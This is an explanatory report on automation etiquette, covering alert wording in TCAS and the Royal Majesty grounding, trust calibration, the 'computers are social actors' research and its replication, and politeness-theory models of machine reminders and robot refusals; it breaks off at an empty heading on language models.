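# Automation Etiquette and the Communication Style of Automated Systems

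## What etiquette means for a machine

Automation etiquette is the set of behaviours that people expect a machine to show or avoid, and from which they infer its intent. The term also covers the study of how a message's wording, timing, forcefulness or warmth changes what users think of a machine and what they do with it. The study began around 2000 in human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the abilities of the people who use them. Researchers first studied cockpits, ships' bridges and control rooms, and the same questions now arise for chatbots.

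Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller, two human factors researchers, took their definition of etiquette from ordinary social life. Every group requires some behaviours and rules out others, and its members use these shared expectations to work out what somebody means by an action or an omission. Most people expect thanks for a present, for example, so a recipient who says nothing still conveys something. Courtesy, in the sense of consideration for other people's feelings, is one part of etiquette under this definition, but a small part in a cockpit. Pilots and air traffic controllers talk in clipped set phrases without causing offence. Crews expect brevity when seconds count, so a blunt warning is good etiquette, and opening it with an apology and hedges would be bad etiquette.

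The wording of an automated alert can affect whether people respond correctly. TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft and issues a "resolution advisory" when one comes too close, recommending a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed. One advisory, "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", meant that the crew should reduce their rate of climb or descent, but it didn't specify a direction, and Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that some crews had manoeuvred the wrong way after hearing it. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, version 7.1 of the software replaced the phrase with "Level-Off, Level-Off" to make the required action clearer. The new phrase is a bare order, but it is better etiquette because it states what the crew should do. The change was slow to make. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes an evaluation of version 7.1, which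 also revised the logic for reversing an advisory, on more than eight million simulated encounters.

### Miller's complaint of 2000

The idea of etiquette for machines began as a complaint at a symposium on adaptive user interfaces (AUIs), programs that decide what to show a user and when. Miller (2000), in *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, argued that a program making such decisions has entered a previously human social structure and should follow its rules, or users would regard it as a boor. He alluded to the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, which most of his audience loathed.

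In a later account, Miller complained more sharply that too many of the clever interfaces of the day behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do and continuing long after it had stopped being useful. He included his own projects in this criticism. Pilots found the first versions of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for helicopter crews, far too willing to help. He also credited Eric Horvitz with raising a similar concern about Microsoft's assistants a year earlier.

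Miller's 2000 paper contained ten rules and no experiments. Several rules deal with error. A machine should make many correct moves for every wrong one, be very easy to override, and not make the same mistake twice. Others deal with the user's attention. A machine should not show off or repeat what the user already knows, and it should be cute only as far as that serves the conversation. Miller drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, under whose maxims for cooperative talk speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say no more than the purpose requires. Miller called his list tentative and allowed that breaking a rule on purpose could sometimes be useful.

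The helicopter project also gave Miller an example of etiquette without politeness. His team noticed that human pilots spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they intended to do. The team therefore added a simple display showing which task the software had inferred the crew was doing, and the crew could correct it by pressing a button. The display followed the convention that crew members declare their intent, without being courteous. Miller reports that performance seems to have improved and that acceptance improved more. It is hard to say how much of this was due to etiquette, since the display also gave the pilots new information and a new means of control.

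### Trust, reliance and calibration

A machine can be right and still be of little use if nobody acts on its output. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller (2001) worried that users might not fully trust an aid even when its conclusions are correct, and they proposed etiquette rules as a remedy. Explaining how etiquette could affect trust requires an account of what trust is.

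This report follows the account of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or following a system's advice. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may be confident enough in her own skill to leave it off.

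Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, in which people rely on a machine beyond its abilities, and distrust leads to disuse, in which they turn down useful help. Lee and See add two more measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so someone who trusts an excellent system about as much as a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the machine in general.

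Lee and See describe three routes to trust. On the analytic route, a user estimates the odds of success by counting the system's successes and failures or studying how it works. This takes time and knowledge, and even experts seldom do it consciously. On the analogical route, a user trusts a machine according to the category it belongs to, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Reputation works in the same way. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were offset the effect. On the affective route, people notice through their emotions that an expectation has failed, and those emotions guide their behaviour when they have no attention to spare for calculation. Lee and See regard this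 route as the core of trust and hold that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse.

An operator who accurately counts a machine's right and wrong alerts should get the same total whether the alerts are curt or polite. But a machine that follows the conventions of a competent colleague encourages users to see it as one, while a machine that interrupts and repeats itself annoys them, which affects how they judge its next piece of advice. Trust can therefore rise or fall while reliability stays the same.

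Whether that is good depends on how much users trusted the machine to begin with. Lee and See warned that building etiquette into a machine could promote appropriate trust or undermine it, because users may misjudge what kind of system it is from its manners and expect abilities it lacks. They also advised caution in applying laboratory results about such judgements to workplaces, where people form them through long experience. Much of their evidence concerns trust between people, so applying it to machines depends in part on the claim that people treat computers socially.

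### The Royal Majesty and the early collision alerts

Parasuraman and Miller illustrated overtrust with the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. On 10 June 1995 the ship, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the sequence in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and takes no account of wind or current. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch and kept steering by the estimates. The crew did not notice the problem for more than 34 hours, by which time the ship was about 17 miles from where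 they thought it was.

The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps like those of a wristwatch, lasting one second in total, and then displayed the letters DR and SOL in very small characters. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console from which the officers ran the ship. Nobody had connected the external alarm it could have triggered, and the console did not indicate the change.

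On the etiquette reading, this breached the officers' expectations. Officers can count on a human navigator to speak up when the signal is lost, so they take silence to mean that all is well. The NTSB report strengthens this reading. Earlier GPS trouble had set off an alarm on the autopilot, and the officers had come to rely on that alarm instead of the receiver's display. On this voyage the alarm was comparing two dead-reckoning positions computed from the same speed and heading data, so the positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. In Lee and See's terms, the officers' trust lacked specificity because it fitted three and a half years of dependable service but not this voyage.

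The system's etiquette explains only part of the grounding. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB also cited poor training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. He also told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not. A second positioning system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regular comparison with it should have exposed the error. The NTSB wanted a much less discreet alarm that sounds continuously until a person silences it.

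Early versions of TCAS II had the opposite fault and sounded too often. The FAA used the word "nuisance" for such advisories in the title of a bulletin, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II) and Nuisance Resolution Advisories* (1994). Many of the unneeded advisories arose when another aircraft climbed or descended fast, intending to level off at a safe distance of 1,000 feet. TCAS had no information about the planned level-off, so it projected that the climb or descent would continue. In an example that Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reproduced, an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute starts to level off at a separation of 1,780 feet, the advisory comes at 1,500 feet, and the tracker detects the levelling only at 1,150 feet. The 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers who responded to an FAA questionnaire reported 359 unnecessary advisories to crews who were following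 normal procedures.

Parasuraman and Miller compare the system to a junior crew member who cries wolf. The crew member is unreliable and makes improper demands on a superior's attention, so the superior stops listening. They say early TCAS was plagued by disuse for this reason. Reports from 1992 describe a milder problem. Pilots complained of false alarms and distraction, but their acceptance of the system was generally high, while some controllers wanted it disabled or restricted to traffic alerts. At Dallas-Fort Worth, crews in level flight followed 37 of 43 corrective advisories. Investigators supposed that in the other six cases the crew could see the other aircraft, knew its intentions, or had heard from a controller that there was no conflict. If so, those six cases look more like sound judgement than disuse, though 43 advisories at one airport is a small sample.

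The fix was a change to the alerting logic. Drumm (1996) records that version 6.04 appeared in late 1992 to cut nuisance advisories, and that the FAA required a corrected version, 6.04a, by the end of 1994. The agency's programme manager told FlightGlobal that unnecessary alerts had since fallen by between 50% and 70%. TCAS is therefore weak evidence that etiquette has a separate influence, because a system that gives fewer false alarms is both better mannered and more reliable. The Royal Majesty case has a similar weakness, since a clearer alarm would have been more informative to the officers as well as more polite. Parasuraman and Miller said that both readings were interpretations after the fact, and in 2004 they reported a simulator experiment on engine faults that varied etiquette and reliability independently.

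### Chatbots, and four outcomes to keep apart

A language model chatbot writes its replies piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. Its developer can make it curt, deferential or affectionate by adding a few lines of instruction or training it further on chosen examples, whereas changing the wording of a cockpit alert requires new software, safety testing and installation across a fleet.

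In either setting, a change of manner can affect liking, trust, reliance and performance. Liking is whether people enjoy dealing with the system, and performance is how well they do the task with its help. Trust and reliance have the meanings given above. One of these does not always predict another. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred an automated aid to a human one but were more likely to reject its help. People who tend to trust automation can be better at detecting its failures. When the automation's reliability was constant in a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency, which measures a general tendency to trust automation, detected 53.4% of its failures. Low scorers, who might seem more watchful, detected 18.7%.

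## Whether people apply social rules to computers

Whether findings about trust between people apply to machines depends on whether people bring their social habits to machines. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford claimed that people do. Researchers call this claim "Computers are social actors" (CASA), after the title of one of the group's papers. A 2026 survey of language models that carry out tasks for a user, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still uses CASA as the theoretical basis for its discussion of machine politeness.

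Reeves and Nass (1996) made the strongest version of the claim in *The Media Equation*, that media equal real life. They argued that people automatically respond to computers and televisions by the rules they use for other people and for physical things, and that experience doesn't stop them. Users can remind themselves that a machine is only a machine, but this takes effort and tends to lapse when they are tired or busy. The group took published findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. By 1996 they counted 35 studies, on subjects ranging from flattery to the personalities of cartoon characters.

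### The politeness experiment

People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are also kinder to a computer that asks about its own performance.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates each worked with a text-only computer that acted as a tutor. It showed them 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked after each one how much they already knew. The students believed that the program chose facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The program told every student that they had got the same eight questions right, and it praised its own teaching to make the polite opinion obvious. Finally, the students rated the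 sessions on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten students did so on the computer that had tutored them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. To keep human touches out of the program, the researchers gave it no face, voice or name and had it call itself "this computer" rather than "I".

Students who answered on the tutoring computer gave higher ratings, and their ratings varied less. The researchers had predicted the smaller spread because white lies resemble each other more than honest opinions do. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives scores of 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with average spreads of 2.0 and 2.5. With ten people in each group, these figures imply a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for the effect of moving to the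 next room. A sample this small can detect only very large differences, so the true effect, if real, is probably smaller. A second study, again with 30 people, found the same pattern with computers that spoke. Reeves and Nass report that voices made people no more polite than text did.

They took this as a warning for product testers that a product collecting its own ratings will probably get inflated ones. The same applies to a chatbot that ends a conversation by asking whether it was helpful. They also argued that because people are polite to machines, they expect politeness back and take offence when they don't get it. The experiment doesn't directly support that inference, because it measured how users rated a computer and did not vary how polite the computer was.

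### Habit, the programmer, or belief

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed people's social responses to computers to habit. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness, in which a few familiar cues trigger a well-rehearsed routine and people stop attending to what makes the present case different. Politeness is such a routine because children practise it for years, and a computer that uses words, takes turns and acts as a tutor provides enough cues to trigger it. Reeves and Nass also proposed an evolutionary explanation, that human brains developed in a world where only people behaved socially.

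One objection is that the students were being polite to whoever wrote the program. When Reeves and Nass asked them, nobody reported having thought of a programmer. The students who used two computers also assumed that one programmer had written the software for both, so if they were being polite to the programmer, they had no reason to be franker on the second machine. The second point is stronger because Reeves and Nass insist elsewhere that people cannot report why they respond socially to machines, so they cannot rely heavily on the students' reports about programmers.

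Experiments that changed who people thought they were dealing with provide better evidence. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* summarises one from the original CASA paper, with 33 participants. People found the machine more capable, more likeable and easier to use when the experimenter called it "the computer" than when the experimenter called it "the programmer". In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction, but told some that they were dealing with computers and others with the programmers. Responses differed, and they also differed when an imagined person in another room replaced the programmer. If users already had a programmer in mind, mentioning one should not have changed their responses. The result doesn't quite settle the matter, because describing a tutoring program as a programmer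 is odd, which may have lowered the ratings.

The remaining alternative explanation is deliberate anthropomorphism, in which people sincerely believe that the computer has feelings or enjoy pretending that it does. In the talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) used the word "anthropomorphism" for the response, but by 2000 he and Moon had rejected that explanation. Their participants used computers daily, and some were programmers. All of them denied that they would change a rating to be polite to a computer, and none mentioned make-believe.

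These denials are evidence against sincere belief but only weak evidence for habit, because people would also deny being polite if something else had caused the difference in ratings. The mindlessness account can be tested. If treating a machine as a mere tool takes effort, tired or distracted people should be more polite to it than rested ones, but the politeness experiments did not vary how tired or distracted people were. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, complained more generally that CASA lacked explicit propositions for others to test. In their revision, mindless habit and conscious anthropomorphism both occur and complement each other.

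### Heyselaar's replication

Heyselaar, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, was the first to repeat the politeness experiment directly, and published the result in *Scientific Reports*. She followed the original scripts, with the same facts, test, self-praise, adjectives and neutral wording. She dropped the paper questionnaire because a change of medium could itself alter the answers. Of her 132 participants, whose average age was 22.7, 74 rated the tutor on the computer they had used and 58 rated it on an identical computer in the next room.

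Both groups gave it 5.7 out of 10. The spread of answers was nearly the same, at 2.2 on the same computer and 2.1 on the other. Heyselaar chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so an effect close to the original one should have been obvious. Her data are still consistent with a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

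Heyselaar acknowledges that her participants may have been polite on both computers. People now assume that computers share data over a network, so participants may have thought the first computer would have access to what they typed into the second. Her scores lend this some support. If politeness had disappeared, ratings on the tutoring computer might have dropped towards the 4.5 that the original students gave on a separate machine. Instead, both her groups gave ratings close to those of the original polite group, in average and spread. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, since Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than Californians did thirty years earlier.

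An earlier CASA experiment adds to this difficulty. According to Human Factors International, 66 people heard the same or different voices from the same or different computers, and they treated different voices as separate social actors but one voice on two computers as a single actor. If people respond to the voice or the program rather than the machine, two computers with identical text screens may not have seemed like two parties. The same objection applies to the original text experiment, which still found a difference.

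### Whether the effect belongs to new technology

Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. She points out that children's extra learning from robot tutors had faded after three weeks in earlier studies, and that people who chatted with a bot over three weeks found it less likeable and less believable each time. Both findings show that enthusiasm wears off, but not that people stop applying social rules, since people also tire of human acquaintances and remain polite to them.

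Her sorting of earlier studies raises a similar doubt. A talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa all produced social responses, and she counts them as new technology. She counts a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021, which did not produce social responses, as no longer new. But few people had much experience with chatbots in 2003. Without a measure of novelty independent of the results, almost any pattern could fit her explanation.

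*The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002) reports a result that fits poorly with the idea that people are polite to computers. Twenty-five people did seven tasks on a handheld computer or a smartphone. None had used a handheld computer before, so novelty should have made them polite, but they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Their performance on the tasks accounted for their attitudes much better than the device's presence did, and Goldstein and colleagues cautiously suggested that politeness may depend on performance. The study was small, with only a handful of users per device.

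Smart speakers pose the opposite problem for the novelty account. *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) reports four laboratory experiments with 407 people in total, run when such speakers had been on sale for years. In the experiment on politeness, with 100 participants, people rated a speaker more highly when they gave the rating to the speaker itself than when they entered it on a separate computer. Part of that gap may come from the change of medium, which Heyselaar had avoided. In another experiment, with 66 participants, people gave more help to a speaker that had helped them earlier. This is better evidence for reciprocity than a rating would be, because it concerns what people did.

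Evidence on chatbots is less direct. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made people feel more strongly that they were dealing with a social partner, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment. Fading novelty could explain the difference, but so could the tendency of first studies to overestimate effects. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's explanation and expects CASA to hold for chatbots because they are still emerging. That assumption becomes less safe the longer people use chatbots.

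Two other accounts can explain why a smart speaker might get polite treatment when a desktop computer doesn't. Lombard and Xu divide social cues by strength. In their account, a face, a gesture or a human-sounding voice is enough on its own to provoke a social response, while language alone may not be. This fits both Schneider's result and Heyselaar's, but not the original finding that text worked as well as speech. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes the other account, in which frequent users gradually build scripts for dealing with machines and use these in place of the ones they learned with people. Experience would then change the rules people apply without necessarily making their behaviour less social. Comparing new and practised users of the same device, in the same-computer and different-computer conditions, would help separate these accounts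 from novelty.

### Social, but less so than with people

CASA includes a modest claim, that people apply some social rules to computers, and a much stronger one, that they treat computers as they treat people. Direct comparisons count against the stronger claim. In Shechtman and Horowitz's (2003) *Media Inequality in Conversation*, a computer gave participants scripted replies in a text conversation, and participants behaved differently when they believed a person was writing the replies. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to engage or appease an interviewer when they believed it was a human rather than a computer. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not show a robot the consideration they show other humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit a robot.

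In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) combined 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in customer service. They found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but still value their performance. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, reviews that meta-analysis and another, and concludes that machines' disadvantage is smaller than researchers had assumed and lies mainly in feelings and perceptions. Neither result tests CASA directly, because a customer can value a fast refund from a chatbot without treating it as a social actor.

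### What etiquette needs from the social premise

Much of machine etiquette would still apply even if Heyselaar were right about every kind of computer. An alert that arrives in the middle of a calculation makes users lose their place whether or not they regard the machine as rude. A crew benefits from the clearer "Level-Off, Level-Off" even if it regards TCAS as just equipment. Operators can learn to discount a usually false alarm simply by keeping count of how often it is wrong. Reeves and Nass recommended Grice's maxims as rules of politeness for computers, but an irrelevant or obscure message also wastes the time of a reader who sees it as mere output.

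People's expectations of how a machine will behave need not come from human manners either. Experience with the equipment can explain why the officers of the Royal Majesty took silence to mean that all was well, without any comparison to a human navigator.

Praise, apologies, warmth and softened orders add little to the information in a message, so they can change trust or reliance only if users take the words as behaviour towards them. Reeves and Nass describe an interface in which a bug made an animated character vanish from the screen, and users were upset because they thought it had left in anger. Users would hardly have felt snubbed if the same bug had removed a toolbar.

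Automation etiquette may matter even if people do not treat the computer itself as a social actor. Someone who reads an insulting automated letter can resent the company that sent it. If users blame the programmer or the firm for a rude message, they may lose trust in the firm and all its products, not just in that machine.

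## How politeness theory turns wording into a calculation

When users respond socially to a machine's wording, a theory of politeness in human conversation can help estimate how much softening a message needs. The linguist Penelope Brown and the social scientist Stephen Levinson published the theory in 1978 and reissued it in 1987. Miller and his colleagues later turned it into an algorithm for scoring what machines say to people.

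### Face, and five ways to deliver a reminder

The theory starts from face, the public self-image that a person claims. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without imposition. A face-threatening act damages one or both. An order threatens negative face because it limits what the hearer does next, and a criticism threatens positive face. Under this definition, almost everything people say to each other is a threat. Miller, Ott and colleagues (2011) note in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling* that even a harmless remark makes the hearer shift attention to the speaker, which is a small imposition.

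A device that reminds someone to take a tablet threatens both kinds of face. It interrupts them and tells them what to do, and it implies that they forgot. Wording that offsets a threat is called redress. Brown and Levinson ranked five strategies by the severity of the threat each one suits, from slight to severe. The invented reminders below illustrate them.

| Strategy | The reminder | What happens to the threat |
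|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "Take your blood pressure tablet now." | Nothing offsets it |
| Positive politeness | "You've kept this up all week, Margaret. Let's do today's tablet." | Approval and closeness offset it |
| Negative politeness | "Sorry to interrupt. Could you take your tablet when you have a moment?" | An apology and an apparent choice offset it |
| Off record | "It's just after eight, and the tablet box is still full." | The hearer has to infer the request |
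| Silence | No reminder | There is no threat, and no message |

Off-record speech works because the speaker can deny having asked for anything. *Politeness Theory and Computer-Mediated Communication* (2003) gives the example of someone who wants to copy a colleague's software and says only that it's a great program but so expensive. Such a hint can be tactful between people, but deniability is less useful in a medication reminder, because a user who doesn't catch the hint may miss a dose.

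Redress also takes words, so the theory is in tension with Grice's advice to be brief and clear. *Polite or Direct?* (2022), a study of how a smart display should talk to older adults, starts from the premise that polite speech can meet people's expectations of conversation and still be reasonably efficient. The practical question is then how much redress is enough.

### The three terms of the formula

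Brown and Levinson answered it with a sum:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

$W_x$ is the weight of the threat in an act $x$, such as a request. $S$ is the speaker and $H$ the hearer. $D(S,H)$ is the social distance between them, which is large for strangers and small for close friends. $P(H,S)$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker. $R_x$ is how much the act itself imposes, which varies with situation and culture. A heavier threat calls for a strategy further down the table, or for more redress within the same strategy.

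The order of the letters in $P(H,S)$ matters. Miller and colleagues define the term as the hearer's power over the speaker, so staff need to be more deferential to their managers than their managers are to them, as expected. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, print the formula as above but describe the term as the speaker's power over the hearer, which would imply the opposite.

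Adding the three terms treats them as separate quantities, and critics doubt that they are. People are often distant from those who have power over them. The size of an imposition also seems to depend on who is asking, since a neighbour who asks about a patient's tablets is prying, while a nurse who does so is doing her job. Lumer and Buschmeier tested part of this objection by asking 88 native German speakers to rate authority and closeness on separate sliders for fictional relationships, such as one with a new colleague or a long-time assistant. Half the participants judged relationships between two people, and the other half judged relationships between a person and a robot. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, power and distance were at most weakly correlated in any relationship. This result supports treating power and distance as separate terms, but it does not show that their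 effects on politeness simply add up, and the study did not measure imposition.

In the same study, participants generally rated people as having more power over a robot, and more distance from it, than with a human in the same role. The differences were statistically significant for three of the six roles that could be compared directly. They disappeared for robots that worked in public as parking inspectors or controlled admission to a restaurant, where people felt they had little power over either a robot or a human. If the formula holds, a robot colleague should use more redress than a human colleague making the same request.

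Brown and Levinson also claimed that their theory holds across cultures, but Japanese is a well-known difficulty. A speaker has to choose verb forms that suit the listener's standing even when remarking on the weather, so the polite form is not there to offset any particular threat. Grainger, who applies the theory to courtroom talk, calls it highly influential and highly controversial. Locher and Watts (2005) object that it is a theory of "facework", or softening threats, rather than of politeness. In their view, it leaves out deliberate rudeness and the large amount of behaviour that people consider merely appropriate rather than polite.

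### Comparing the threat with the redress

Brown and Levinson's formula estimates a threat, but a designer also needs to know whether a given wording offsets it. Miller, working with Peggy Wu and Harry Funk, added the missing half by giving a value to each piece of redress, such as a "please" or an apology, and comparing the total with the threat. If $V$ is the total value of the redress, the balance is

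$$B = V - W$$

A balance near zero seems normal and attracts no notice. A deficit seems rude, and a surplus seems over-polite. This partly answers Locher and Watts's complaint, because the model includes both rudeness and speech that is simply appropriate. But it still treats rudeness as a shortage of politeness, which fits curt requests better than insults.

Suppose a reminder device has been in a woman's kitchen for a year. On an arbitrary scale, let the social distance between them be 1, her power over the device 2 (she can unplug it) and the imposition of taking a tablet 1. These add up to a threat of 4. The device plays the message "Sorry to interrupt, but could you take your tablet now, please?" If the apology counts as 2, "could you" as 1 and "please" as 1, the redress is also 4. The balance is zero, so she hears an ordinary reminder.

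Now suppose the device arrived yesterday. Distance rises to 4 and the threat to 7, so the same sentence leaves a deficit of 3 and sounds a little presumptuous. A longer message, with a fuller apology and an "if it isn't too much trouble", might carry 7 points of redress, enough to match the threat. On the old device, that longer message would leave a surplus of 3, and the owner might find it fussy or even sarcastic. If a designer chose one polite wording for the whole life of the product, it would be wrong either at the start or later on.

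The owner of the new device may conclude that it is rude, or she may change her mind about the relationship. If she lowers the distance from 4 to 1, the deficit disappears and the device sounds like a member of the household. If she decides that it speaks for her doctor, her power over it might fall from 2 to 0, which removes two of the three missing points. She might also decide that taking a tablet is a smaller matter than she had thought. People use this flexibility on purpose. Truman State University's teaching page *Power & Solidarity* explains that speakers change how polite they are to renegotiate how close they are or who is in charge, and that they mostly do so indirectly because an open attempt could bring an embarrassing rejection.

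Belief revision makes the model more realistic but harder to test. If researchers can choose the values of distance, power and imposition after seeing how someone reacts to a message, they can make the model fit almost any reaction. For a fair test, they have to set the values before anyone hears the message.

The bare formula also doesn't account for emergencies. If the woman reaches for a second dose by mistake, the device should play "Stop, you've already taken that one." This warning imposes more than a reminder does and contains no redress, so the formula gives a large deficit, yet few people would be offended. Brown and Levinson accepted that urgency excuses bald speech, and Miller's group included urgency among the factors they model. The exception is central to automation etiquette because so many machine messages are warnings.

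### Testing the model on reminders

Miller's group applied the model to a medication reminder system for older people. The model's scores predicted well how polite people would find different wordings of a reminder when a machine delivered them. In a field test of one such system, politeness was important to users, but the researchers found no sign that users expected or wanted the most polite wording available, and suspected that such wording might not be productive either.

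The balance model predicts that result, since too much politeness is also a fault. A simpler explanation is that very polite reminders are usually long, and someone who hears one every day may object to its length, whatever they think of its politeness. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary politeness while keeping length constant.

Bickmore, Mauer and colleagues studied reminders that interrupt people at work to prompt healthy behavior, such as exercising or taking medication. Interruptions that people found more polite had better predicted long-term adherence. This is some reason not to make reminders too blunt, although a correlation with predicted adherence is weaker evidence than a count of people who kept exercising.

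Miller's group also compared the model's scores with the judgements of raters, first trained and then untrained. The group concluded that the model matches American perceptions of politeness well and broadly predicts when a polite directive will improve compliance. In the model, culture determines the values of power, distance and imposition, and what counts as redress, while the structure of the calculation stays the same. This answers part of the objection about universality, but agreement with American raters cannot show that the structure suits other cultures.

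The model accounted for the effects of social distance better than for those of power. This is a problem for an algorithm meant for machines. A person can usually switch a machine off, so a difference in power is among the most obvious features of their relationship.

### When a robot refuses

A reminder mildly threatens the listener's face, and the speaker would prefer to reduce that threat. When a robot refuses an unethical command, the threat is intentional, because the refusal is meant to express disapproval. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) proposed that the face threat in such a refusal should be proportional to the seriousness of the request. They argued that a harsh reply to a trivial request would offend, while a gentle reply to a serious one might seem to condone it. They counted only the threat to the human's face and assumed that robots have none. Miller,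 by contrast, holds that people attribute face to any agent they believe has intentions.

Jackson and colleagues showed 58 people online videos in which a robot called Pepper teaches two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper replies with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated the robot's harshness on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant just right.

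The ratings supported the proposal, but unevenly. The evidence was overwhelming that the rebuke was too harsh for someone who only wanted a hint, and only this combination clearly made the robot less likeable. The evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet request was weak, although participants found the robot much too polite in that case, at 67 out of 100. The gentle reply did not make looking in the wallet seem more acceptable, which had been the main worry about being too soft. Jackson and colleagues concluded that a designer in doubt should choose the less threatening refusal. The experiment tested only two requests and two replies, so it provided little evidence about refusals in between.

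In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) tested a wider range. They invited 31 people (average age 23.5) to play a member of a team building a circuit with a robot. While a teammate called Sam was out of the room, participants asked the robot to do four things: give them the code Sam needed to collect his pay, take minutes off the team's time, agree that Sam was unqualified, and pretend, as a joke, not to recognise him. The robot answered each request in all four of Brown and Levinson's spoken strategies. The table gives the main part of each reply and the average ratings out of 7.

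| Strategy | Part of the robot's reply | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 4.95 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Positive politeness | "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 3.27 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Negative politeness | "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
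| Off record | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 2.93 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

Brown and Levinson's ranking did not hold for the robot's replies. The off-record reply should have been the gentlest, but participants found the formal, apologetic reply gentler. They also judged the two direct replies, bald and formal, more effective than the two indirect ones, and the formal reply the most appropriate overall. The data did not support human-style proportionality, in which each step up in seriousness calls for a harsher strategy.

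Mott and colleagues recommend a restricted version, which they call "bounded proportionality". A robot would refuse baldly when a request could cost somebody money, refuse formally when it could hurt somebody's feelings, and never use the indirect strategies. The case for avoiding indirectness is stronger than the case for switching between the two direct styles. The formal reply had the highest average appropriateness rating for every request, including the two involving money, so the argument for refusing baldly depends on the bald reply's somewhat higher effectiveness ratings for those two requests.

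The result may partly reflect the particular sentences used, because each strategy had only one reply. The positive reply opened with "Hey friend" but went on to a sarcastic question, and positive politeness can be warmer than that. "What a thing to say" contains no refusal, so its low score for effectiveness is unsurprising. Pepper's question was also indirect, but it named the offence and did well enough in answer to the request for a hint. Participants were also acting out a story and rated the replies without having to obey them, so the study cannot show which refusal would stop someone from cheating.

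Even so, the formula's social distance term suggests why a robot's attempts at friendliness might fail. "Hey friend" implies a small social distance, but Lumer and Buschmeier's participants judged robots to be more distant than humans in the same jobs. An apology or an appeal to the team's rules doesn't imply closeness. Mott and colleagues similarly suggest that people may find it disingenuous for a robot to claim closeness or belonging, and they add that plain, formal speech may help users remember that they are dealing with a robot.

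### Language models and the habit of hedging

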